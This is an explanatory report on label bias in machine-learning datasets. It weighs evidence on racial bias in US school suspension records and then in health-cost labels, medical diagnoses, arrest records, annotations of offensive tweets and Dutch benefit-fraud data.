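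They don't think experiments can settle which features should change along with race or sex. In a US Supreme Court case, an employer had dismissed a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have dismissed. If someone used such dismissals as labels for poor work, whether the labels were biased by sex would depend on which comparison they chose.

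### Bias before the decision and without a decider

The perception reading gives the definition of label bias a clear meaning wherever a person assigns the label and knows or guesses the group, as with many suspensions, performance reviews and admissions scores. However, it measures one decision at a time, and a label can result from several.

Suppose teachers refer 50% of misbehaving pupils in group 0 and 75% in group 1, and administrators then suspend 80% of referred pupils in both groups. The suspension rates among misbehaving pupils are

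group 0: 50% × 80% = 40%

group 1: 75% × 80% = 60%.

D(1) is 20 points, yet an experiment that changed the names on referrals would show no bias among administrators. To detect the bias, researchers would also have to test the teachers.

Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees with similar files at similar rates, and cautioned that this did not cover discrimination in earlier decisions such as arrests. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that discrimination in charging can't be neatly separated from earlier discrimination, because past discrimination has shaped what prosecutors perceive when they perceive race. That may be true of the prosecutors' thinking, but a dataset can contain bias from the arrests even if the prosecutors add none, so each stage is worth measuring separately.

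On the strict reading of the 2018 definition, label bias can also arise without anyone perceiving race. Staff at a strict school may never learn a pupil's race. No person assigns the label when a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, but the model may be less accurate in some languages. Researchers can still test part of each path with an experiment Holland would accept, such as moving pupils between schools by lottery or translating the reports. This would show how strictness or language affects the labels. Whether that effect is also an effect of race depends on why one group's children more often attend strict schools, or why its reports are more often in a language the model reads less accurately.

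## How far do school suspension records reflect differential treatment?

In the 2017–18 school year, Black pupils made up 15% of enrolment in American public schools and received 38% of the suspensions, according to Brookings' *Disciplinary referrals, teachers, and the sources of racial disciplinary disproportionalities*. Their suspension rate was about three and a half times that of other pupils. This gap could reflect unequal punishment for the same behaviour, as in Hinnefeld and colleagues' example, or a difference in behaviour. Most researchers who have tried to separate the two explanations conclude that race has some effect on punishment, but they disagree widely about how much.

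### How a suspension enters the record

A suspension starts with something a pupil does. An adult has to notice it and decide whether to refer the pupil to the office. A principal or assistant principal then chooses a punishment, and the school enters the offence and the punishment in its database.

Race can affect behaviour itself. Barrett, McEachin and colleagues (2019), in *Disparities in Student Discipline by Race and Family Income*, give the example of Black pupils who act out because their teachers expect less of them. Differences in suspensions that arise this way reflect real differences in behaviour, as do those that arise from the effect of poverty on behaviour, so they aren't label bias.

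Race can also affect what adults notice. Barrett and colleagues describe an experiment by Gilliam and others, who asked 132 early-childhood teachers to look for challenging behaviour in videos of a Black boy, a Black girl, a white boy and a white girl. The researchers had chosen videos that showed none. Eye tracking showed that the teachers spent a disproportionate share of the time watching the Black children, especially the boy. Teachers who watch one group more closely will catch more of its misbehaviour, even if they respond in the same way to everything they see.

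Liu, Hayes and Gershenson (2022) point out in *From referrals to suspensions* that teachers may play down, reclassify or excuse some pupils' misbehaviour at the referral stage. In the large Californian district they studied, 26% of Black pupils and 5% of white pupils had at least one referral in a year. Among pupils at the same school with similar backgrounds, grades and disciplinary histories, the gap was still ten percentage points. This figure doesn't separate differences in conduct from differences in treatment, because nobody recorded what pupils did before a teacher referred them.

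A few teachers account for much of the referral gap. Brookings reports that 72 teachers in the same district made 34.8% of all referrals over four years. Including the most frequent referrers raised the average difference between Black and white pupils from 1.6 referrals to 3.4. The increase came mainly from offences such as defiance, which depend more on the teacher's judgement than violence does. Black pupils were also less likely to get a referral when they had a Black teacher. This suggests the teacher matters, but it isn't necessarily evidence that white teachers are biased. Black pupils may behave better around Black teachers, as the working paper *Unpacking the Drivers of Racial Disparities in School Suspension and Expulsion* (Owens and McLanahan, 2018) notes about a similar finding.

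Administrators then have wide discretion over the punishment. In *Discipline Beyond Suspensions*, Lee, Liu and Penner (2026) studied a southern district where 10.7% of referrals for the mildest class of offence ended in an out-of-school suspension, while 18.8% of those for the most serious offences ended in nothing harsher than guidance, such as a talk with an administrator. Parents can influence the result too. In *Equal Time for Equal Crime?*, Shi and Zhu count it as racial bias if white parents contest punishments more often and administrators therefore punish their children more lightly.

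Raze and Waddell (2024), in *Does the salience of race mitigate gaps in disciplinary outcomes?*, found that 34% of boys' fighting offences in Washington state came from schools that never linked two pupils to the same incident. Researchers therefore cannot compare the participants in those fights.

### What studies of referred pupils leave out

Many studies start with the referral because the records start there. These studies can't detect bias in who gets referred, and that bias can also hide unequal punishment after the referral.

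Suppose two groups of pupils are each involved in 100 serious and 100 minor incidents. Teachers refer every serious incident, but 20% of minor ones in group 0 and 60% in group 1. Administrators are also harsher on group 1. They suspend pupils for 88% of its serious referrals and 40% of its minor ones, compared with 80% and 20% for group 0.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents referred | 100 | 100 |
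| Suspensions for them | 80 | 88 |
| Minor incidents referred | 20 | 60 |
| Suspensions for them | 4 | 24 |
| Share of all referrals that end in suspension | 84/120 = 70% | 112/160 = 70% |

Group 1 receives a third more suspensions for identical conduct, and both teachers and administrators treat it more harshly. Yet someone with data only on referred pupils, and no good measure of how serious each incident was, would find no difference between the groups. If the administrators had treated both groups alike, they would have suspended 92 of the 160 pupils referred in group 1, or 57.5%, and would have looked lenient towards that group. Owens and McLanahan make the general point in their working paper that if teachers refer Black boys for less serious behaviour, studies that look only at referred pupils will underestimate the effect of race on punishment.

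Much of the gap in suspensions between Black and white pupils exists by the time of referral. In Shi and Zhu's data for North Carolina, 27% of Black pupils and 13% of white pupils were referred in a given year, and 21% and 8% were suspended. If referred Black pupils had been suspended at the same rate as referred white pupils, about 17% of Black pupils would have been suspended, and the gap would have shrunk from 13 percentage points to about nine. So roughly two-thirds of the gap comes from differences in how pupils behave, what staff notice and what staff refer, in unknown proportions.

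### Pupils punished for the same incident

Same-incident comparisons deal with the problem that one fight or disruption may be worse than another. Researchers take incidents that involved pupils of different races and fit an equation such as

punishment of pupil i in incident j = θ_j + β × Black_i + error,

where θ_j stands for everything the participants share, including the school, the day and the seriousness of the incident. With one Black and one white pupil in each incident and no other variables, β is the average punishment of the Black pupils minus that of the white pupils. It estimates D(1), the effect of race on the label when conduct is fixed, but only for the administrator's decision, and only if both pupils behaved equally badly on average.

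| Study | Records | Pupils compared | Extra punishment for Black pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | Louisiana, 2000–2014 | Two pupils suspended for fighting at the same school on the same day | 0.05 days |
| Shi and Zhu | North Carolina, 2008–2018 | Two pupils referred for the same incident of any kind | 0.4 points more likely to get a suspension; 0.05 days |
| Liu and colleagues | A Californian district, 2016–2020 | Pupils referred for the same incident of any kind | 2.3 points more likely to get a suspension; 0.05 days |
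| Lee and colleagues | A southern district, 2022–2024 | Pupils referred for the same fight | 2.5 points more likely to get an out-of-school suspension |

The Louisiana records covered only pupils whom schools had suspended, and did not show who had fought whom. Barrett and colleagues therefore looked for days on which a school had suspended exactly two pupils for fighting, one Black and one white, and found 20,142 such cases. The two suspensions were the same length in 79.6% of cases, the Black pupil's was longer in 11.2%, and the white pupil's was longer in 9.2%. This method misses every fight after which the school suspended only one of the two pupils, where treatment would be most unequal.

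Tulane University's *Study examines school discipline disparities for black and low-income students* puts the Louisiana result at about one extra day of suspension for every 20 fights. Griffith, in *Racial discipline discrepancies in Louisiana schools*, converts this to 25 minutes per fight and asks whether that could change the course of anyone's life. That is a fair question about harm, but for label bias, how often race changes the record matters more. The extra 25 minutes would not affect a model trained on a yes-or-no label.

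The other three studies used referrals, so they included pupils who were not suspended. In North Carolina, the difference of 0.4 points is 6% of the gap in suspension rates between Black and white pupils who had been referred, and the difference in length is 12% of the corresponding gap in days. These are shares of the gaps among referred pupils only, and most of the overall suspension gap arises before that stage. The 0.4-point difference is no longer statistically significant once Shi and Zhu allow for pupils' characteristics, such as family poverty and disability. The difference in length is more robust, and is still 0.04 days among pupils with no earlier referrals.

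In California, schools suspended only 2.6% of the white pupils involved in such incidents, so the extra 2.3 points for Black pupils almost doubles the risk. The gap in days of suspension is about the same in California and North Carolina, but proportionally it is much larger in California. White pupils in the Californian incidents averaged 0.038 days, and Black pupils averaged more than twice that. In North Carolina, white pupils averaged 1.31 days per referral, so the extra 0.05 days is an increase of less than 4%.

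Lee and colleagues have the most recent and most detailed data, with 47 possible responses to a referral. Among pupils referred for breaking the same rule, they found little difference by race across all offences combined. For fighting, Black pupils were 3.6 percentage points more likely than white pupils to get an out-of-school suspension. Comparing only pupils in the same fight reduced the gap to 2.5 points, against a suspension rate of about 44% for white pupils. The smaller gap is marginally significant, meaning that if race made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large between 5% and 10% of the time.

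White pupils in the same fight were more likely to lose a privilege as their harshest punishment. In the comparison by rule, they were 1.8 percentage points more likely to get an in-school suspension. A dataset that counted both in-school and out-of-school suspensions as positive labels would therefore show a racial difference of about 1.8 points for fighting, half the difference it would show if it counted only out-of-school suspensions. The amount of label bias depends partly on which punishments the developer counts as positive labels.

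The studies disagree about which offences show the most bias. Liu and colleagues found it mainly in high schools and in violent incidents, with almost none for defiance. Shi and Zhu found it mainly in subjective offences, such as insubordination, but they count an offence as subjective if the rules allow a wide range of punishments, even if the offence itself is clearly defined. Their contrast between subjective and objective offences also holds only for whether a pupil is suspended. The difference in suspension length was 0.06 days for objective offences and 0.055 for subjective ones, although only the second was statistically significant.

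Most incidents involve one pupil, such as a pupil talking back to a teacher alone, and same-incident comparisons provide little evidence about these. In North Carolina, about 2% of incidents involved one Black and one white pupil. The best evidence of unequal punishment therefore concerns fights, where the true label is also easiest to determine.

### Did both pupils behave alike?

Two pupils in the same fight may have behaved differently, and the records don't show who started it or who kept going after the other stopped. If Black pupils were more often the aggressors, the gaps in the table could exist even if administrators were fair. The estimates would understate the real bias if white pupils were more often the aggressors.

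Liu and colleagues suggest looking at offences that are less likely to have an instigator, such as drug use or skipping class. This check is largely inconclusive because their sample had only 109 drug referrals in incidents with pupils of different races, and schools suspended almost no white pupils for skipping class.

Shi and Zhu make a better comparison. They follow the same Black pupils across several incidents and compare those that involved a white pupil with those that involved another Black pupil. Black pupils were 0.5 percentage points more likely to be the only one suspended when the other pupil was white, and their suspensions were 0.07 days longer relative to the other pupil's. Fixed differences between pupils, such as some always being more aggressive, can't explain this result because the same pupils appear in both kinds of incident. Pupils might still behave differently depending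 on whom they are facing.

A pupil's past record is harder to account for. Many schools punish repeat offenders more severely. Liu and colleagues give the example of a white pupil on a first referral and a Black pupil on a third. If the Black pupil is suspended for five days and the white pupil for two, the school may only be applying its rule on repeat offences. Most researchers therefore hold earlier referrals or suspensions fixed in at least some of their comparisons. But Barrett and colleagues warn that earlier suspensions may themselves reflect bias. If they do, race affects the current punishment through the biased record, a path that does not run through current conduct. The strict reading of the 2018 definition counts that path as label bias, but holding past records fixed removes it from the estimate.

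### When the administrator sees both pupils at once

Raze and Waddell compared white pupils with all pupils of colour in the same fights in Washington, and found no significant difference in suspension or expulsion in either high schools or lower grades. They included only boys' fights in which nobody needed professional medical attention. Pupils of colour were about one percentage point less likely than white pupils to be suspended or expelled in high schools, and about one point more likely in lower grades.

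In high schools, pupils of colour who fought each other were suspended for two-thirds of a day longer than white pupils who fought each other. But pupils of colour who fought white pupils received about the same punishment as white pupils in all-white fights.

Raze and Waddell suggest that administrators take more care to be even-handed when they discipline a white pupil and a pupil of colour for the same incident, because unequal treatment would be obvious. If so, same-incident comparisons measure bias where it is likely to be smallest. Barrett and colleagues had raised the same possibility for Louisiana, and in North Carolina, too, the raw racial gaps were larger for incidents with only one pupil. However, comparing pupils from different fights is less reliable than comparing pupils in the same fight, because fights in the same category vary in severity and the all-white fights may have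 been milder.

### Judging identical behaviour

Shoshana Jarvis, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes an experiment by Jason Okonofua and Jennifer Eberhardt that closely resembles the invented case of Greg and Jamal. Teachers read about a pupil who disrupted class once and was insubordinate once. The pupil had either a white-sounding name, such as Greg, or a Black-sounding name, such as Darnell.

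Teachers recommended equally severe discipline for the Black and white pupils after the first incident, but more severe discipline for the Black pupil after the second. Jarvis and Okonofua later ran a similar experiment with assistant principals, who were harsher on the Black pupil after the first incident as well. Teachers and assistant principals who read about a Black pupil were more likely to see the pupil as a troublemaker.

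These experiments provide the clearest evidence that perceived race can change a decision about discipline, and the second tested the staff who usually decide on suspensions. But the participants rated a story about a stranger. At school they would know the pupil, and perhaps the parents, and would have to answer for the result. The experiments also don't measure how much of the gap in real suspensions comes from such judgements. Barrett and colleagues mention a second study by Gilliam and colleagues that found no relationship between children's race and whether teachers thought schools should suspend or expel them.

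### Dividing up the whole gap

The published version of *Unpacking the Drivers of Racial Disparities in School Suspension and Expulsion* (Owens and McLanahan, 2020) tries to explain the whole gap between Black and white children, including whatever happens before a referral. It attributes 46% of the gap to differences in how schools treat and support children who behave similarly, 21% to the different schools that Black and white children attend, and 9% to differences in behaviour. About a quarter of the gap remains unexplained.

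The data come from a study that followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Parents and teachers both rated the children's behaviour at about age five, before most of them had been disciplined at school. The analysis covers suspensions and expulsions up to age nine. Including parents' ratings gives some protection against teachers' stereotypes. Because behaviour was measured early, harsh treatment at school can't have caused it.

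A general rating of a five-year-old is weak evidence of what the child did on the day of a suspension. Suppose one group's suspension rate is ten points higher than another's, and six of those points come from differences in behaviour. If the ratings capture only half of those differences, the analysis will attribute three points to behaviour and may count the other three as differential treatment. The 46% could therefore be too high. Owens and McLanahan obtained similar results with ratings from age nine, which makes a large change in behaviour after age five a less likely explanation, but ratings at both ages could miss the same differences. The 46% also includes differences in support, such as how much help a child gets before problems arise, which may change the child's behaviour as well as the school's response.

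### Does earlier behaviour explain the gap?

The strongest contrary result comes from Wright and colleagues, who in 2014 analysed a national survey of children who started kindergarten in 1998. As Owens and McLanahan summarise it in their working paper, differences in behaviour at school entry and in third grade accounted for the entire racial gap in suspensions by eighth grade. If so, suspension records might have no label bias. The finding was also a key piece of research behind the federal government's 2018 decision to withdraw guidance meant to reduce suspensions, according to *Prior problem behaviors do not account for the racial suspension gap* (Huang, 2020).

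Huang reanalysed the public version of the same survey and concluded that the 2014 finding was mainly due to sample selection bias, meaning that the pupils who remained in the analysis were not representative. The racial gap persisted in every alternative model he tried. Because he used the same survey, his reanalysis is a more serious problem for the 2014 finding than a different result from other data would be.

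Owens and McLanahan object to using behaviour ratings made after children start school. If teachers treat Black boys more harshly and the boys respond by behaving worse, holding their later behaviour fixed hides some of the effect of that treatment. This is possible, but *Socioeconomic, Ethnic, Racial, and Gender Gaps in Children’s Social/Behavioral Skills* reports that racial gaps in these skills hardly changed during the first three years of school. If unequal treatment were making behaviour diverge quickly, the gaps should have grown.

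Teachers' ratings may also be biased in the same way as their referrals, in which case adjusting for them would overstate how much of the gap behaviour explains. Huang and Cornell (2017), in *Student attitudes and behaviors as explanations for the Black-White suspension gap*, avoided this problem by asking 38,398 high-school pupils about their own risky behaviour and aggressive attitudes. Lee and colleagues list the study among those in which racial gaps remain after adjusting for reported behaviour. However, pupils may not admit to everything when reporting on themselves.

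Another contrary result comes from Kinsler's 2011 study of North Carolina, which Barrett and colleagues summarise. It found that teachers referred Black pupils more often, but that Black and white pupils then received similar punishments for the same type of offence. Fights were an exception, with suspensions about 20% longer for Black pupils, but this difference was not significant when Kinsler compared only pupils suspended for fighting at the same school on the same day. Shi and Zhu later used better data from the same state, with an identifier for each incident, and found a small difference.

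The evidence weighs against the claim that differences in behaviour explain the whole gap. They may still explain part of it, but no study here measures behaviour well enough to estimate how much.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The 6% from North Carolina and the 46% from Owens and McLanahan are shares of different gaps. The 6% covers only what administrators do after a referral. About a third of North Carolina's overall gap arises at that stage, so 6% of that third would be very roughly 2% of the whole. The 46% covers everything from a teacher noticing a student's behavior to the final punishment. Both figures could be right if most unequal treatment happens before the referral.

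Studies that compare pupils involved in the same incident can't measure any effect of stricter schools, because those pupils attend the same school. Barrett and colleagues found that differences within schools made up at least half of Louisiana's gap in suspension rates between Black and white pupils in kindergarten and from fifth grade on. The rest came from Black and white pupils attending different schools or districts. Same-incident studies also depend on the rare cases in which administrators judge pupils of different races together.

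The estimate also depends on how behaviour is measured. Comparing pupils involved in the same incident matches their conduct closely but covers few suspensions, so it probably underestimates unequal treatment overall. Behaviour ratings cover every child but match conduct only loosely, so they may well overestimate it. Neither figure is a strict bound, because Black and white pupils in the same fight could have behaved differently, with either group behaving worse.

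### How well does the suspension example hold up?

The evidence supports the claim that suspension is a biased label for misbehaviour. Experiments show that a pupil's perceived race can change the discipline that teachers and assistant principals recommend. Records of real decisions in Louisiana, North Carolina and California show differences in the same direction, and the 2026 study adds weaker evidence from another southern district. In Washington, the difference appears between pupils in different fights but not between pupils in the same fight.

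The size of the bias is much less certain. Calculating flip rates requires knowing how many pupils in each group misbehaved, including those whom no adult noticed or reported. Barrett and colleagues point out that if a teacher overlooks one pupil's swearing, researchers will probably never know about it. Even a large number of referral records can't fill that gap.

The evidence also doesn't support treating the whole racial gap in suspensions as label bias. Even Owens and McLanahan, whose estimate of unequal treatment is the highest here, attribute part of the gap to behaviour and part to the schools that children attend. Whether the 21% they attribute to schools counts as label bias depends on the earlier question about strict schools. If it does, and if it reflects harsher rules and not other differences between the schools, label bias could account for up to 67% of the gap. If it doesn't,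 the figure is at most 46%. A developer who adjusted the labels until both groups had equal suspension rates would be assuming that label bias accounts for the entire gap.

### Suspension as a label and as an input

All of this concerns suspension as a label for misbehaviour. The Pittsburgh model predicts suspension itself, so its label is accurate, but staff could still misread the score. A pupil may be at high risk because their teacher refers pupils readily, and counselling the pupil would not address that cause.

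People and models can also use past suspensions to predict other things. Administrators do this when they give repeat offenders longer suspensions. Jarvis writes for SPSP that prosecutors also do it when they cite a young defendant's school record as evidence of a history of misbehaviour. But a suspension can be stronger evidence of serious misconduct for some pupils than for others. In the example with serious and minor incidents, 80 of the 84 suspensions in group 0 (95%) were for serious incidents, compared with 88 of the 112 in group 1 (79%). Anyone who treats a past suspension as equally strong evidence in both groups will judge group 1 too harshly.

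An unfair suspension can be a good input for other predictions. Shi and Zhu cite research by Bacher-Hicks and colleagues, which found that pupils assigned to stricter middle schools, where suspensions averaged 0.38 days more, were 15% more likely to drop out later. If suspensions help cause pupils to drop out, a school predicting who is at risk should count undeserved suspensions too.

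## In which other records has label bias been measured?

Suspensions are hard to study mainly because nobody knows how all the pupils behaved. Some other records are easier to check because a second source comes closer to the truth. The table lists five of these records and how race can affect each one without changing the true label.

| Record | True label (Y) | Recorded label (Ỹ) | Path that bypasses the true label |
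|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Need for health care | Cost of care | Access to care, trust in doctors, treatment by doctors |
| Medical records | Disease | Diagnosis | Who gets tested, and what doctors write down |
| Oxygen readings | Oxygen in the blood | Reading on the device | Skin pigmentation |
| Police records | Offence | Arrest | Where police look, and how hard they investigate |
| Labelled tweets | Offensive message | Annotator's judgement | Dialect |

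### Health spending

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra appointments and dedicated nurses to people with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm uses one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs in the next year. It does not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted risk was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

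The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, so the result doesn't depend only on counting conditions.

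The bias came from the label, which was the cost of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. The difference was $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same particular conditions. The causal definition requires this comparison, with health need in place of conduct.

Black patients had higher average costs than white patients ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 conditions against 1.2. The unadjusted average costs therefore gave no sign that the label understated Black patients' needs.

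Several factors could explain the lower spending. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) emphasizes socioeconomic status and access to insurance. Everyone in this hospital's sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain the lower spending there. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, the demands of jobs and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. They also cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor. Whichever factor matters most, the spending record understates how much care these patients need.

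### What happened when the label changed

The best-known figures from this study come from a simulation. Among the patients above the 97th percentile, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off until the patients at the margin were equally sick. These replacements raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%, so the second figure is not the output of a trained model.

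They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated as highest risk.

| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
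| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The model became worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so whether it improved depends on the programme's purpose.

Doctors did little to correct the original scores, although they could see patients' records. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

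The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

After the study came out, New York's regulators told Optum, the company behind the algorithm, to stop using it or produce evidence against the findings, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. A federal rule of May 2024, reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024), requires health organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to identify a tool depends on its inputs, so it would cover the algorithm in the study, which used age and sex. A similar tool with the same biased label could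 fall outside the duty if it used none of the listed traits.

### Are diagnoses a better label?

The number of chronic conditions is also a recorded label, since it comes from diagnoses. Someone who rarely sees a doctor may be ill without a diagnosis. If Black patients at the hospital had less access to care, the count probably understates their illness too.

Researchers can check diagnoses if they test everyone. UK Biobank, a large British health study, took blood from all its participants when they enrolled, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the results for 186,449 participants with their medical records. Of those whose blood results were typical of diabetes, 19% had no diagnosis or treatment on record. For anaemia, the figure was 62%.

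The anaemia records missed white participants with low haemoglobin more often than non-white participants, which is not the direction one might expect from the American study. Among participants with haemoglobin in the anaemia range, 36% of white participants and 57% of non-white participants had a record of the condition, so the flip rates were 64% and 43%. Within this group, the most deprived participants were also more likely to have a record than the least deprived (45% compared with 34%).

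Jeong and colleagues then followed the people without a record. Over the next five years, non-white participants were 14 percentage points more likely to be diagnosed with or treated for anaemia, and differences in severity did not explain this. Part of the gap came from inherited blood disorders such as sickle-cell disease, which are recorded as anaemia and are more common in non-white participants. Excluding the codes for these disorders reduced the gap to 11 points, and the data can't show what caused the rest.

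Clinicians may also have been right not to diagnose some participants, because a single low reading doesn't establish a disease. Among participants who still had no recorded diagnosis when the study retested them years later, only 26% were still in the anaemia range.

Jeong and colleagues trained one diabetes model on recorded diagnoses and another on blood test results, then had each choose a tenth of the participants with no record of diabetes for testing. Among the non-white participants in this group whose blood test results were in the diabetes range, the model trained on diagnoses found 32% and the model trained on blood tests found 89%.

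Most of that improvement came from testing more non-white participants rather than from choosing better among them. The second model selected 74% of all non-white participants for testing, while the first selected 26%, and choosing 74% at random would have found about 74% of the cases. Testing more of them was reasonable, because undetected blood results in the diabetes range were almost four times as common in that group.

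Even the blood test may be a slightly biased label. It measures HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Jeong and colleagues cite evidence that HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. Some of the extra cases among non-white participants may therefore not be diabetes.

Other medical devices have larger errors. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) cites research on pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, that found they missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Training labels taken from these readings would be biased even if every doctor and nurse treated patients identically.

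### Arrests for violent crime

Courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, but developers usually train the underlying models on arrests. This is a concern because police may arrest Black offenders more readily than white offenders for the same crime, though the evidence for violent crime is more complicated.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, used reports that police in 16 American states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept the nearly 3.5 million incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. The reports describe the offender even when police arrest nobody, so researchers can calculate the share of known offences that led to an arrest.

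| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every offence, though the gaps for murder and rape are small when comparing offenders in the same state. Arrest is still a poor label for rape, because about three-quarters of the known offences led to no arrest. But the error is nearly the same size in both groups, so it is closer to the "equal error" of the earlier examples than to label bias by race.

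Much of the gap for assault comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates.

Michigan's figures allow a rough estimate of how much one city can contribute. Detroit had 36% of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and 2% of those by white offenders. The arrest rate was 20% in Detroit and 43% elsewhere. If race made no difference within either area, the statewide arrest rates would be

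Black offenders: 36% × 20% + 64% × 43% = 35%

white offenders: 2% × 20% + 98% × 43% = 43%.

Detroit alone would therefore produce a gap of about eight points, while the actual gap in Michigan was 14.

As with the strict schools, this counts as label bias on the strict reading of the 2018 definition, because race affects where people live. But here the record understates violence by Black offenders relative to violence by white offenders.

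This is not necessarily good for Black communities. At least four-fifths of the assaults involved two people of the same race, so when police don't arrest a Black offender for an assault, the victim is usually Black too. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police after years of heavy policing may be less willing to help them.

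Fogliato and colleagues describe a study by Lantz and Wenger of similar records, which included crimes with several offenders. Overall, arrests were less likely when the offender was Black. But when Black and white people had committed a crime together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Like the comparison of pupils in the same fight, this comparison holds the place, the victim and the police force fixed. It suggests that police may treat Black offenders more harshly than white offenders in the same incident. The evidence is limited because the offenders may have played different parts in the crime.

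Fogliato and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of race by statistical adjustment, and found that the result depended on which incidents they included. White offenders were generally more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was white, but this difference was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. They concluded that their model could not support any causal claim about race.

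All these rates leave out crimes that police never heard about. The records also count most Hispanic people as white and may include wrongful arrests. They therefore show how arrests relate to known offences, which is only part of what a court wants to predict.

### Arrests for drugs and speeding

Police usually learn of a robbery from the victim, but a drug sale has no victim to report it, so the record depends more on where officers look. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle by Beckett and others, who used surveys and field observations to estimate who was delivering drugs. Because police concentrated their resources in certain areas, the arrest rate was higher for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did.

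Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also cite a study by Cai and others, who used mobile phone movement data to estimate how often people sped. After adjusting for speeding, they still found differences in the number of tickets between neighbourhoods. The phone data make this an unusually direct check on a police record. However, the study compares neighbourhoods, so it establishes label bias by race only if the neighbourhoods with more tickets for the same amount of speeding also differ in the race of their drivers.

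The direction of label bias in arrests therefore seems to differ by offence. A label such as "arrested for any crime within two years" combines offences, so its net bias depends on their mix. Restricting the label to violent crime, as many evaluations of risk scores do, avoids the problems with drug and traffic arrests but not the large differences between cities.

### Judgements of offensive language

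To filter abusive messages, companies train models on examples that people have labelled. Li and colleagues report that in 2019 Sap and others found racial bias in several widely used collections of tweets. Annotators were more likely to label a tweet as offensive if it appeared to be in African American English, a group of dialects that many Black Americans speak. Models trained on these labels could then block messages from the same speakers.

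People may say different things in different dialects, so a stronger test would give annotators the same message in two dialects. Even then, someone would have to decide what the true label is. A word that sounds insulting to an outsider may be friendly between people who use it every day, so an annotator who doesn't know the dialect can mislabel it without hostility. As with insubordination, there may be no fact about offensiveness apart from how some group would take the message.

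Li and colleagues' formula for label bias compares how often labels are correct in each group, so it would miss some biased labels. Suppose there are 1,000 tweets in each of two dialects, and 100 in each are offensive. Annotators wrongly flag 45 harmless tweets in the first dialect and overlook 45 offensive ones in the second. The labels are 95.5% accurate in both dialects, yet 145 tweets are labeled offensive in the first and 55 in the second. Under the causal definition, the labels are biased because annotators flag 5% of harmless tweets in the first dialect and none in the second.

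Language models now do some of this labelling. Researchers can test them in the same way, by changing the dialect of a message but not its meaning and checking whether the label changes. The models may have learned from people's biased judgements, and a developer who trains a second model on the first models' labels could pass the errors on. Ceccon and colleagues warn that partly automated labels are especially likely to reinforce such biases. This warning is general, so the size of the effect has to be measured for each model and task.

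### Benefit fraud

In the health spending case, every patient had a cost on record, and the problem was what that cost was used to measure. Favier and colleagues suggest that in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tips from the public may instead have distorted who was in the data.

Some invented numbers show how correct labels could still mislead a model. Suppose there are 20 fraudsters among the Dutch claimants and 20 among an equal number of foreign claimants. Neighbours report two of the Dutch fraudsters and ten of the foreign ones, and the tax administration adds 100 honest claimants from each group for comparison. The shares of fraudsters in the dataset are then

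Dutch claimants: 2/102 = 2%

foreign claimants: 10/110 = 9%.

Every label is correct, but foreign claimants look more than four times as likely to commit fraud. This is sample bias, and checking the labels would not reveal it. The administration would need to find the missing fraudsters, for instance by auditing claimants at random.

Favier and colleagues do not measure this effect, and label bias could also have contributed. If officials recorded people as fraudsters because of a tip alone, false tips would have produced false labels, with more of them in whichever group neighbours were more likely to accuse.

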